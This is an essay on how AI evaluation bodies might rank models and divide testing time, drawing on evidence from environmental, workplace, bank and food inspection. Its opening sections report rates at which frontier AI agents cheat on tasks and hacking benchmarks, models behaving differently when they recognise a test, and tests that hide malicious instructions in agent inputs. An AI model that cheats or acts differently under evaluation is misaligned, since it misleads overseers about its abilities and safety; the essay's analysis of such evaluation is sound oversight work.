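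The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for some of the models, each based on 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. These are all advanced models from two companies, so the comparison reveals little about weaker ones. But if more capable models don't cheat more often, training compute probably won't predict cheating, though it may still help predict how much damage a cheating model could do.

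Public benchmarks measure ability more directly, but their scores can be too high. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks and checked each run for cheating. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high, enough to change a ranking. For example, a model that passes half the tasks but solves a tenth of them without cheating would rank above one that solves 40 per cent without cheating.

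An evaluation body that uses benchmark results should therefore find out whether anyone has checked the runs for cheating. It should also treat any cheating as a separate input, because breaking rules to reach a goal may itself make a model dangerous.

Developers' safety reports are the most detailed source on many models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes dozens of pages to the danger that the company's models might pursue goals of their own, and lists ways its assessment could be wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes sections on testing by outside organisations. These reports can show evaluators what a company has tested and where it is least certain.

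Anthropic's conclusions deserve less weight than the details it reports, because the company is judging its own product. Many of its headline claims also use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which a later test can't easily prove wrong. An evaluation body could ask developers to predict specific results, such as how long specialists will need to get past a safeguard, and then compare the predictions with its own tests. If a developer's predictions proved reliable, its next report would deserve more trust. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes any score based on past tests less reliable, whoever ran them.

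The developer's reputation is the easiest predictor to use, but recent figures show how misleading it can be. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives the rates for 9 of the 20 models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for some of them.

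| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

A model's developer gives some indication of how often the model will cheat, since the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it predicts an individual model's rate poorly. Google's models ranged from 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even within the Gemini 4 generation, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

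Small differences in the table may be chance. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between Google's best and worst results is far too large for an error of that size to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, so it isn't a completely disinterested source.

A developer's good reputation for one kind of behaviour may not extend to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan test, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI's models cheated least, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in the British institute's simulations of supply-chain attacks. An evaluation body should therefore give most weight to a recent test of the same model for the same hazard, and rely on the developer's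 reputation mainly for models that nobody has tested.

### Scores and unaided judgement

Inspectors have to choose somehow, so it is fair to ask only that a risk score do better than their unaided judgement, which also has a poor record. *Accounting for failure* describes how a "club culture" at the Bristol Royal Infirmary helped high death rates among child heart patients go unnoticed. It also describes hospitals that made themselves look better for inspectors' visits. Northern Rock's low rating came from a panel's judgement, and Chicago's inspectors differed enormously in how often they found violations.

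The hazardous waste test is the best evidence for this reply, because it compared a score directly with the choices of experienced staff. E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, from the research group that built the model, reports an 82 per cent increase in the detection of serious violators at no extra cost. The model's results on past data had not convinced EPA regulators, so the researchers proposed the test. After it, the agency decided to use the model nationwide.

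Conditions favoured that success. The researchers had nearly two decades of records, and they were predicting something fairly definite, a severe violation of known rules. The CQC was trying to predict the quality of a whole hospital trust, which is much harder to define. The hospital study shows that the CQC's tool was poor, but it didn't compare the score with the inspectors' own guesses, so we can't tell whether they would have chosen better.

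Some AI evaluations come close to the EPA's conditions, because automated tests give comparable results for many models. Gray Swan has tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. A score based on such results could plausibly be better than staff judgment for choosing which models' safeguards to examine in depth. Evaluators have no comparable record for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, or that a developer's security will fail. A score for those risks mostly organises expert opinion. It may be worth using because colleagues can see and challenge its assumptions, but nobody should assume it is more accurate than the experts.

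An evaluation body could copy the EPA's contest by having staff choose half of its tests and using the score to select the other half, but it would have few tests to compare. Suppose the tests chosen by staff reveal a serious problem 20 per cent of the time and those selected by score 36 per cent, an improvement similar to the EPA's. By the usual statistical standard, the body would need about 120 tests on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would take more than five years at 45 light checks a year, or more than thirty at seven deep assessments a year.

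Several institutes could reach that number sooner by pooling their results. A single body can start with an easier step that doesn't change which models it examines. Before every test, it can write down the score's prediction and the staff's prediction, then compare both with the result.

A more accurate score helps only if it changes what inspectors do. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give EPA inspectors access, in stages, to risk scores for air pollution. The researchers estimate that the model behind the scores could almost double the rate at which inspectors find violations. The trial would test whether inspectors follow the model's predictions.

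## From a score to hours of evaluation

A risk score ranks models, but an evaluation body still has to decide how many weeks to spend on each one. The riskiest model isn't always the one where an evaluation does the most good, because others may already have tested it thoroughly, or its developer may be unable to fix what the evaluators find. So the simplest rule, starting with the highest score and working down until the time runs out, can waste a lot of time.

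### What a week of evaluation is worth

An evaluation reduces harm directly only if it finds a problem and someone then corrects it. The body can estimate the value of each evaluator-week like this:

value per week = (expected harm × chance of finding a correctable problem × share of harm then averted) / evaluator-weeks

Expected harm is the average harm the model would do if nobody evaluated it. The table applies the formula to the four invented models from earlier, with harm in arbitrary units. A ranks first by risk score, followed by B, D and C.

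| Model | Expected harm | Chance of finding a correctable problem | Share of harm averted | Evaluator-weeks | Harm averted | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed frontier model | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| B: open-weight model | 80 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| C: small firm's biology model | 40 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 12.0 | 4.00 |
| D: internal model | 70 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 14.7 | 2.45 |

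Outside bodies have already tested A, so another evaluation has only a one in five chance of finding something new that the developer can fix. Evaluators are more likely to find a problem in B, but people have already downloaded its weights, so a corrected version would prevent only a tenth of the harm. Nobody outside the companies has tested C or D, and both developers can still change or withdraw their models.

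Suppose the body has 12 evaluator-weeks. If it chooses by risk score, it evaluates A and B, uses all its time and prevents 13.2 units of harm. If it chooses by value per week, it evaluates C and D, prevents 26.7 units and has three weeks left over.

B's value is low mostly because it has already been released. If evaluators had tested it before its release, the developer could have held back the weights, and the share of harm averted might have been 0.7 instead of 0.1. The value per week would then have been 5.6, the highest of the four. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models come after release, so most of their benefit has to come from warning other people.

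The formula leaves out such warnings. Open-weight models have recently matched closed frontier models within four to seven months, so testing A also gives early notice of what a model like B will be able to do. Suppose that finding a dangerous hacking ability in A would lead companies and utilities to repair their systems in time to avert half of the 80 units of harm from the next open-weight model. If the chance of such a finding is one in five, that raises A's value by 8 units to 18. Evaluating A and C would then avert 30 units in 11 weeks, more than evaluating C and D. D would still be worth slightly more per week than A, but A would use more of the available time. A body with few weeks available should therefore compare the total harm averted by each set of evaluations it could complete, as well as the value of each evaluation per week.

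This extra value exists only if the result changes what somebody does. If the utilities would repair their systems anyway, or would ignore the warning, testing A is worth no more than before.

An evaluation body would have to guess most of these inputs at first. It could improve its guesses by recording, after every test, whether it found a problem and whether the developer fixed it. Some choices would stay the same even if the guesses were quite wrong. For example, if the chance of finding a correctable problem in C were half as high, C would still be worth 2.0 per week, compared with 1.25 for A.

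### Evidence from workplaces, factories and banks

A lottery at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) provides some of the best evidence on where inspections do the most good. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces that had reported the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, it estimated how many visits it could make, and software picked that many workplaces at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure the effect of an inspection, and found that each one prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

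They then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have averted by choosing workplaces differently. Sending inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries, which is close to the value formula above, could have averted up to twice as many. Sending them where a statistical model predicted the most injuries would have averted nearly as many. In an appendix, Johnson and colleagues checked whether OSHA could have done this with only the data it had at the time. In that check, targeting by predicted injuries did at least as well as targeting by predicted effect.

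One likely reason is that risk is easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. Researchers can compare a predicted number of injuries with the number that occurs. But to check a predicted effect, they would need to know the number of injuries at the same workplace both with and without an inspection, and they can observe only one.

OSHA's own method had two weaknesses that an AI risk score could share. It relied on past injuries, and *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, points out that a bad record doesn't prove that a workplace is dangerous today. It also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, which ignores size. A factory with 1,000 workers and 5 injuries per 100 has 50 injuries, while a workshop with 50 workers and 12 per 100 has 6. A 9 per cent reduction prevents 4.5 injuries at the factory and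 about 0.5 at the workshop, yet the workshop ranks higher. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to rank models by how often they misbehave and ignore how many people use them.

The effect of inspections may be smaller than 9 per cent. The analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a reduction of 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which fell just short of statistical significance, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research. That figure is probably too low, because it doesn't adjust for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected in a later year. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even at 0.8 injuries per inspection, it spent roughly $4,250 to prevent each serious injury. Johnson and colleagues estimate that such an injury costs society about $53,500.

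An evaluation body can safely ignore the value formula and work on improving its risk score only if evaluations avert a similar share of harm for every model. In the invented example, that share runs from 0.1 for B to 0.7 for D, so ignoring it would lead to poor choices. The body should at least adjust the score for facts it can observe, such as whether the weights are public and whether another institute has already run the same tests.

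An evaluation body should be more careful about estimating how willing a developer is to fix problems. The formula gives a low value to testing a developer that ignores what evaluators tell it, so that developer would escape scrutiny. The OSHA results suggest that an inspectorate loses little by ignoring such differences when choosing whom to inspect. An evaluation body could base the share on what the developer is able to fix, and deal with refusals separately.

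J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* provides evidence on how much inspectors' own judgement adds. It describes an experiment with 960 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers chose 481 of the plants at random and paid for enough extra visits to bring them up to the legal minimum number of visits. They spread the extra visits randomly across those plants, so that the state pollution board couldn't choose where they went.

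Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, used the results to model the board's behaviour. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the model, these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, even though the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

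The Gujarat result is consistent with the American hazardous waste test, since the same inspectors could choose better than a lottery, as the board did, but worse than a good score, as the EPA did. An evaluation body without a tested score should therefore let experienced staff choose many of its subjects. Random evaluations will probably avert less harm than those chosen by staff or by a score, so the reason to reserve some time for them is to learn about the score.

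Bank supervision shows what happens when an agency moves its hours from one group to another. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) studied the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors. In the paper's 2021 version, they estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowered its chance of severe trouble in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent, and by 8 points for the worst-rated banks.

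Supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the worst-rated banks as on the safest ones. But time spent on risky banks achieved so much more that supervisors would have had to shift even more hours to them to minimise the average chance of trouble. An agency can therefore spend far more time on its riskiest subjects than on the others and still spend too little on them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors also moved hours from small banks to large ones. With size and risk held constant, hours fell by about 20 per cent at small banks and rose by about 90 per cent at large ones. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average risk across all banks went up. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on how much worse a large bank's failure is than a small one's. If one large failure can bring down many other firms, the shift may have been sensible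 even though more banks got into trouble.

An evaluation body that concentrates on the largest AI developers makes a similar trade-off. The bank figures come from a statistical model, not an experiment, so their exact size is uncertain, but they suggest that extra attention to large subjects can mean less for small ones. Eisenbach (2016) found that when trouble at some banks required more supervision, supervisors took the hours from small banks and gave large banks as much attention as before. An AI incident at a major developer could similarly take evaluators away from open-weight models and small biology firms for months. A body can limit this by setting in advance how many weeks an emergency may take from other work.

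Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts also had its own supervisors, and some districts were much more short-staffed than others. The researchers estimated that sharing hours across districts would have made banks safer on average. National AI institutes have the same problem when several of them test one family of models. If one institute's next week on a familiar model is worth 1 unit, and another institute could spend that week on an untested model and get 4 units, the two would do better to divide the models between them.

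### Raising scrutiny after a violation

So far the body has planned its hours once, from what it knows at the start of the year. It can also increase scrutiny when a developer breaks a rule or a promise, and reduce it when the developer improves. This gives developers a reason to behave well even if the body can rarely inspect them.

The economist Winston Harrington published a well-known model of this in 1988. In the model, a regulator divides firms into a relaxed group and a watched group, and inspects the watched firms more often. When an inspector catches a relaxed firm breaking the rules, the firm joins the watched group, and it can return by complying.

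Suppose complying costs a firm 10 a month and the law limits fines to 20. Each month, the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of inspecting a relaxed firm and a 40 per cent chance of inspecting a watched firm. It fines only watched firms. A watched firm that complies has a 5 per cent chance each month of returning to the relaxed group.

A firm that always breaks the rules ends up in the watched group permanently and pays an average of 8 a month in fines. A firm that complies only while it is in the watched group spends half its time in each group, so complying costs it an average of 5 a month. The firm is therefore better off complying while it is watched, even though the expected fine of 8 is less than the 10 it costs to comply that month. On average, the regulator inspects this firm in 22.5 per cent of months. If the regulator inspected it at that same rate all the time, the expected fine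 would be only 4.5 and the firm would never comply.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much escalation achieves under the US Clean Air Act. The EPA can designate a plant a high priority violator for serious or repeated violations, which brings more inspections and higher fines. An earlier version of the paper (2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. Its fine for another small release in 2012 was double what it had been for similar releases. The refinery left the category in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

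The researchers estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would have been 164 per cent higher for the same total fines. To keep damage at its actual level, the EPA would have had to raise fines by 519 per cent. Making fines rise even more steeply for high-priority violators would have had little further effect.

Most AI evaluation bodies can't fine anyone, but scrutiny can be a penalty in itself. The 2018 version of the study estimated that being a high priority violator cost the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 every three months, on top of the fines it paid. It suggested that damage to the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours might explain this. An AI developer would also have reasons to avoid a longer evaluation before each release, especially if its competitors faced only a short one.

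An evaluation body could increase scrutiny when a developer conceals an incident, when tests contradict its safety claims, or when it fails to fix a problem by an agreed date. The developer should also be able to return to normal scrutiny, for example after two releases without a serious finding. In Harrington's model, a closely watched firm complies because it can return to the less scrutinized group, so a permanent penalty would remove its reason to comply.

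An incident that a developer honestly reports should bring less extra scrutiny than one that outsiders discover. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to hide incidents. The body should examine the reported incident, but save the longer-lasting increase in scrutiny for concealment and for problems that stay unfixed.

Voluntary arrangements limit how far an evaluation body can escalate scrutiny. A developer that dislikes extra scrutiny from the British or American institute can stop sharing its models, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access. Escalation also works only when an inspectorate can tolerate the first violation, which it can't for a model that might help someone release a pathogen. The most hazardous models therefore need a deep evaluation even if their developers have perfect records.

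### Light tests before deep ones

The UK AI Security Institute set out three tiers of testing for escalating scrutiny of individual models. It called the tiers its ideal end state, so it may not have tested every model this way.

| Tier | What starts it | Main work | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light | A need to find possible concerns quickly | Automated tests in many subject areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
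| 2: standard | Light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability over earlier models | Attempts to draw out more ability, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3: elevated | A large jump in ability or worrying results in tier 2 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies | Several weeks |

The trigger for tier 2 could miss dangerous open-weight models. The AI Security Institute compares a model's abilities with the previous state of the art, which is a good way to notice new abilities at the frontier. But an open-weight model that only matches last year's best closed model would show no increase over the state of the art, although it could be the more dangerous of the two. For open-weight models, the trigger should be a fixed level of ability.

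Light checks save time because they rule out models that don't need a deep evaluation. Suppose a body has 25 models to check in one risk area, and five of them are dangerous. As in the earlier example, a light check takes one evaluator-week and a deep evaluation takes six. Assume that a deep evaluation always identifies a dangerous model. If the body spends 60 evaluator-weeks on deep evaluations of ten models chosen at random, it finds two dangerous models on average.

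Now suppose the body starts with a light check of all 25 models, which flags four of the five dangerous models and two of the 20 safe ones. The light checks take 25 weeks, and deep evaluations of the six flagged models take another 36. In 61 weeks, the body finds four dangerous models, twice as many as before.

That gain depends on the light check catching most of the dangerous models. If it flagged only two of the five, plus the same two safe models, the body would spend 49 weeks and find two dangerous models. It would save 11 weeks compared with random deep evaluations but find no more dangerous models, and it would have passed three. Others might then treat those three as safe, which could be worse than having no result for them.

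The body could make the light check stricter, so that a lower level of ability triggers a deep evaluation. Suppose the stricter check catches all five dangerous models but also flags eight safe ones. Deep evaluations of all 13 would bring the total to 103 weeks. If the body had only 61 weeks, it could deeply evaluate six of the 13 and would find 2.3 dangerous models on average, fewer than with the original check. A stricter light check helps only if the body has enough time for the extra models it flags, or another way to choose among them.

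The AI Security Institute did not know how often its light tests produced false negatives, but there are reasons to expect some. Automated tests don't show how people use a model. The institute also found that performance could vary greatly between kinds of hacking task, so a weak result on one kind doesn't rule out dangerous ability on another.

An evaluation body should therefore describe a model that passes only tier 1 as "not examined in depth" rather than "safe". It should also check a sample of such models more thoroughly to estimate the false negative rate.

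### The burden on developers

The value formula includes the evaluators' time but not the developer's. A deep evaluation may need the developer's engineers to set up special access and answer questions, and waiting for the results can delay a release. Institutes that depend on voluntary cooperation have to keep this burden acceptable to developers. Under EU law, the AI Office must be able to show that its demands are proportionate.

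*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) sets out three conditions a regulator's measure must meet to be proportionate. It must be suitable, meaning reasonably effective at achieving a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning nothing less restrictive would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. The article points out that nobody has a method for deciding how much AI evaluation these conditions justify.

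Tiered testing solves part of the problem. If a light test could settle whether a model is dangerous, a regulator would find it hard to argue that a deep one was necessary. But a less restrictive test makes a deep one unnecessary only if it is equally effective, and a light test that misses many dangerous models isn't. Measuring the light test's false negative rate would therefore help a regulator decide when to skip deep evaluations and justify the ones it runs.

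The value formula could help with the condition of balance, because a regulator using it has to write down the expected benefit. For model C, that benefit is 12 units of harm averted. If the company's costs, measured in the same units, were clearly larger, the regulator would need a cheaper test. The estimate would be rough, but a developer could at least challenge its assumptions.

Small companies are the hardest case. Three weeks of questions might occupy a large part of the firm that built C, while the developer of A would hardly notice. Yet a small company's biology model can do as much harm as a large company's if it helps someone design a pathogen. The body should therefore try to reduce the burden on the firm before it makes the test less thorough. It could send its own engineers, pay for the computing, or share another institute's results so that the firm doesn't have to answer the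 same questions twice.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals would replace occasional evaluations with people who work inside a developer permanently. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Amodei's announcement that outside evaluators would have permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices.

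Amodei's reason was that a company controls what its own reports contain. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission in the essay that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among these principles.

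The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). A company that invites evaluators, as Anthropic does, can choose them and end their access, but a law could take both decisions away from it.

Resident evaluators would be most useful for models like D, which a company uses only internally. They could learn that such a model exists, see how staff use it, and notice when the company gives it more access or removes a safeguard. An outside team, by contrast, usually sees one version of a model for a few weeks. A resident could also tell the evaluation body when a light test was due, so the body wouldn't have to rely on the developer to announce each change.

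Resident teams would also take up a lot of capacity. If the body with four teams and 180 evaluator-weeks a year put one team inside each of three developers, it would use 135 weeks and have 45 left for everyone else. Suppose a resident team cut an evaluation like D's from six weeks to three. D's value per week would double to 4.9, but the team would need to speed up 15 such evaluations a year to save the 45 weeks it uses. Few developers release that many important models, so the case for resident teams depends on what they discover between evaluations.

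Permanent contact can also make evaluators less independent. People who share an office with a developer's staff may come to accept the developer's assumptions or hope to work there later. The body could rotate residents every year or so, let them report problems without the company's approval, and have colleagues elsewhere review their reports. It would lose some knowledge of the company with each rotation, but a new team might question things that its predecessors had stopped noticing.

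The bank study suggests one reason resident teams might still suit the largest developers. Supervising a bank that was 10 per cent larger took only about 6 per cent more resources. If AI developers are similar, a team that already knows a company's security and internal tools could cover additional models there with less effort than a new team would need. But resident teams at large developers shouldn't use up the hours needed for open-weight models and small firms. In the example above, the body could place teams at two developers instead of three and keep 90 weeks, half its capacity, for everyone else.

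## What happens to models and developers that score low

An evaluation body will have little time for most of the models and developers on its list, however it divides that time. Inspectorates are in the same position. Black and Baldwin observe that a small share of firms usually accounts for the high risks, so most of the firms and sites an inspectorate oversees have low scores. In their article on low-ranked sites, they consider how far a regulator can withdraw from such sites and conclude that it can't ignore them.

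### Why low risks need attention

Small risks can add up. One farm that washes its milking parlour into a stream does little damage, but thousands of farms doing so can pollute a river system. An inspectorate that scores each farm separately will rate them all low and miss the serious risk that scoring the activity would reveal. An evaluation body could make the same mistake with open-weight models if it scored hundreds of fine-tuned copies one by one without considering the family as a whole.

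A low-risk site can also become riskier between visits. A factory may start using different chemicals, or waste may pile up at a site that used to clear it quickly. Managers may become careless, sometimes because inspectors have stopped coming.

The public may not accept the inspectorate's ranking either. Noise and smells do modest environmental harm, but people expect someone to deal with them. After an accident at a low-scored site, officials have to explain why it was a low priority and, harder still, why similar sites will stay low priority. Black and Baldwin point out that "low risk" in practice means low priority. The attention a regulator plans to give a site may not match the danger there.

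Some evidence suggests that inspectorates can safely visit less often. Black and Baldwin cite two studies suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them barely change how quickly compliance declines. In the OSHA lottery, however, inspections prevented injuries. Average compliance is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because it can hold steady while one neglected site becomes very dangerous.

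Black and Baldwin surveyed just over a hundred field officers at the four environment agencies of the United Kingdom and Ireland. With a few exceptions, the agencies used the same methods at low-risk sites as at high-risk ones, only less often or less intensively. Many officers said that changes in risk were hard to spot and often came to light through complaints. The gaps between inspections can be very long. At one time, Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years.

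### The GRID matrix

An inspectorate has options besides visiting less often. Black and Baldwin list 22 tools in three groups. Screening tools determine who needs a permit or must register. Monitoring tools include inspections, self-certification, audits by outside firms, and indirect measures such as sampling the water downstream of a group of farms. Engagement tools include information campaigns, financial incentives, and work with manufacturers on safer equipment.

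They designed a matrix for choosing among these tools, called Good Regulatory Intervention Design, or GRID. A regulator using it first identifies why a risk is low. An inherent low risk couldn't cause intolerable harm even if it were badly managed, while a net low risk could, but good management currently prevents it. Either kind may be stable, or may change or accumulate before the regulator's next review. The regulator then assesses whether the operator wants to comply and has the knowledge, money and organisation to do so. GRID suggests an intensity of regulation for each combination.

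| Operator | Inherent, stable | Net, stable | Inherent, may change or accumulate | Net, may change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well motivated, high capacity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Well motivated, low capacity | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less motivated, high capacity | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less motivated, low capacity | Medium | Medium | High | High |

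"High" here means high compared with other low risks. The operator's attitude makes more difference in this matrix than the type of risk, since a willing and capable operator gets light treatment in every column and an unwilling one never does.

Black and Baldwin tested the matrix with officials on septic tanks. The officials chose the bottom right box because owners tend to forget about their tanks and know little about maintaining them, and the pollution can build up in groundwater and lakes. They ruled out routine inspections because there were too many tanks (Ireland alone has more than 300,000). They preferred to sample water to find out where to look more closely. They also favored information campaigns, self-certification by owners, and work with industry on better designs.

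Ireland's environment agency later developed a national inspection plan for septic tanks, according to LSE's *Making waste treatment a safer business*. A court had found in 2009 that Ireland was breaching a European directive, and the plan helped the country show that it was complying. Black and Baldwin worked at LSE, and the university's account shows that agencies used their research but does not show that pollution fell.

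Few AI models belong in the matrix's stable columns. A small open-weight model may be an inherent low risk today, but its users can add tools or train it further. A powerful model that a company uses internally under strict limits is a net low risk, but stops being one if the company relaxes the limits or someone steals the weights. A low score that depends on a safeguard should therefore lapse when the safeguard changes.

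The rows are harder to apply. A regulator can judge a farmer's attitude from years of visits, but an AI developer may be new, and a friendly manner is easy to fake. Evaluators would do better to rely on conduct they can check, such as whether the developer has fixed earlier problems on time. A small university team may be willing to cooperate but have nobody who knows how to test for dangerous biology. Such a team needs help with testing more than closer supervision.

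### The Canadian listeria outbreak

In 2024, plant-based milk contaminated with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* caused 20 reported illnesses and three deaths in Canada, according to Narcity's *FOI documents suggest plant-milk facility was 'haven for listeria,' experts say*. Fifteen people needed hospital treatment. The milk came from a factory in Pickering, Ontario, run by Joriki, a contractor that packaged drinks for Danone Canada.

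According to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Statement on the conclusion of the food safety investigation* (2024), a 2021 assessment based on factors such as the type of food and the manufacturing process did not rate the factory as high-risk. The agency therefore carried out no licence inspection there before the outbreak. The statement doesn't give the factory's exact risk category. The method behind the 2021 rating is also unclear, because the agency's auditors later reported that manufactured foods became part of its risk model only in April 2023.

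Accounts of the last visit differ. Richmond News' *The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's reliance on third-party audits is a risk* reports that The Globe and Mail found no inspector had visited the factory for five years. The agency says it visited in response to complaints about possible allergens, odd tastes and mould, which it received in 2018, 2019 and 2023–24. It doesn't say which complaints led to visits, so both accounts could be true if inspectors went only after the earlier ones. Either way, the agency had carried out no routine inspection of the factory's listeria precautions.

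When investigators did examine Joriki's factory, they found that the company had not properly swabbed surfaces or tested finished products for listeria. They never confirmed how the bacterium first got into the factory, but they noted that contamination could have occurred after pasteurization, which kills listeria.

The low rating was understandable. Plant-based drinks had never been linked to illness in Canada, and a three-year survey of them that the agency completed in 2022 found no listeria in its samples. A risk model that starts from past illness, as the Canadian one does, will give such a product a low score. But the survey tested products, not each factory's precautions, so it couldn't show what would happen when one factory neglected its cleaning.

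According to the Hillman Foundation's *Grant Robertson and Kathryn Blaze Baum*, Joriki had also failed to report a listeria finding, though the rules required it to. According to the same page, the agency was short of inspectors, and its algorithm gave priority to meat plants and to companies exporting to the United States, where a problem could start a trade dispute. Giving priority to exporters protected Canadian trade more than consumers in Canada.

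After the outbreak, the agency's inspector general visited 54 food factories, concentrating on makers of plant-based products. The Globe and Mail's *Federal probe into deadly listeria outbreak finds major flaws with algorithm* reports that the agency had never visited 26 of them, although its own rules required an inspection every year. About 40 per cent were breaking food safety regulations. Three had critical problems that needed an immediate response. One temporarily lost its licence, and the other two gave theirs up.

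The agency then began a much larger check, in which it planned to examine more than 2,400 licensed factories that had never been inspected (Robertson and Blaze Baum, 2025, *Federal food-safety regulator launches inspection blitz after deadly listeria outbreak*). If critical problems were as common there as among the inspector general's 54, about 130 factories would have them. This is only a rough estimate, because the 54 were not a random sample.

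### Low priorities in finance, pollution and schools

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to individual British savers and collapsed in January 2019. More than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million, roughly £20,000 each, according to the government's announcement, *Independent investigation into the FCA’s regulation and supervision*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the successors to the FSA, had authorised LCF. But LCF was a small firm with no dedicated supervisor, and it did not need authorisation to issue its own bonds.

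The official investigation, Gloster (2020), concluded that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did not supervise London Capital & Finance effectively. The FCA accepted all nine recommendations the investigation made to it. The Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* examined the FCA's "reactive and siloed culture", its handling of calls and letters from outsiders, and the limits of its remit.

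LCF was a low priority for the FCA, and the business that put savers at risk was outside the FCA's normal remit. Yet the FCA's authorisation could make the whole firm look safe. An AI developer could look safe in a similar way if an evaluation body has checked its harmless chatbot but not its biology model. The body should therefore state which of a developer's activities it has examined, so that nobody mistakes one check for general approval.

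The Environment Agency grades pollution incidents from category 1, the most serious, to category 4. In January 2022, The Guardian reported that the Agency had told staff in an internal briefing to disregard reports of low-impact incidents, those in categories 3 and 4, because it couldn't afford to investigate them. This saves time for serious spills. But an officer who grades an incident from a caller's description can't find out that the grade is wrong unless someone visits the site, and repeated minor reports about one stretch of river may be the first sign of a larger problem.

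English schools provide a broader test of leaving good performers alone. From 2012 to 2020, schools that the inspectorate Ofsted had rated "outstanding" were exempt from routine inspection. When inspectors returned in the 2021–22 school year, more than four in five of the exempt schools that received a full inspection lost the top rating. Most dropped one grade, to "good", but about a fifth fell to one of the two lowest.

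Those results exaggerate the decline among exempt schools as a whole. Ofsted began with the schools it had gone longest without inspecting, and it had changed its criteria in 2019, so some schools may have lost the rating without getting worse. Even so, parents had been choosing schools based on ratings that were often more than a decade old.

### How a low score sustains itself

In these cases, a low score (or, for schools, a high rating) led to fewer inspections, so officials collected little new information that might have given them reason to change the score. A site's wrongly low score can therefore remain until somebody gets hurt, whereas a wrongly high one tends to be corrected when an inspector visits and finds that the site is safe.

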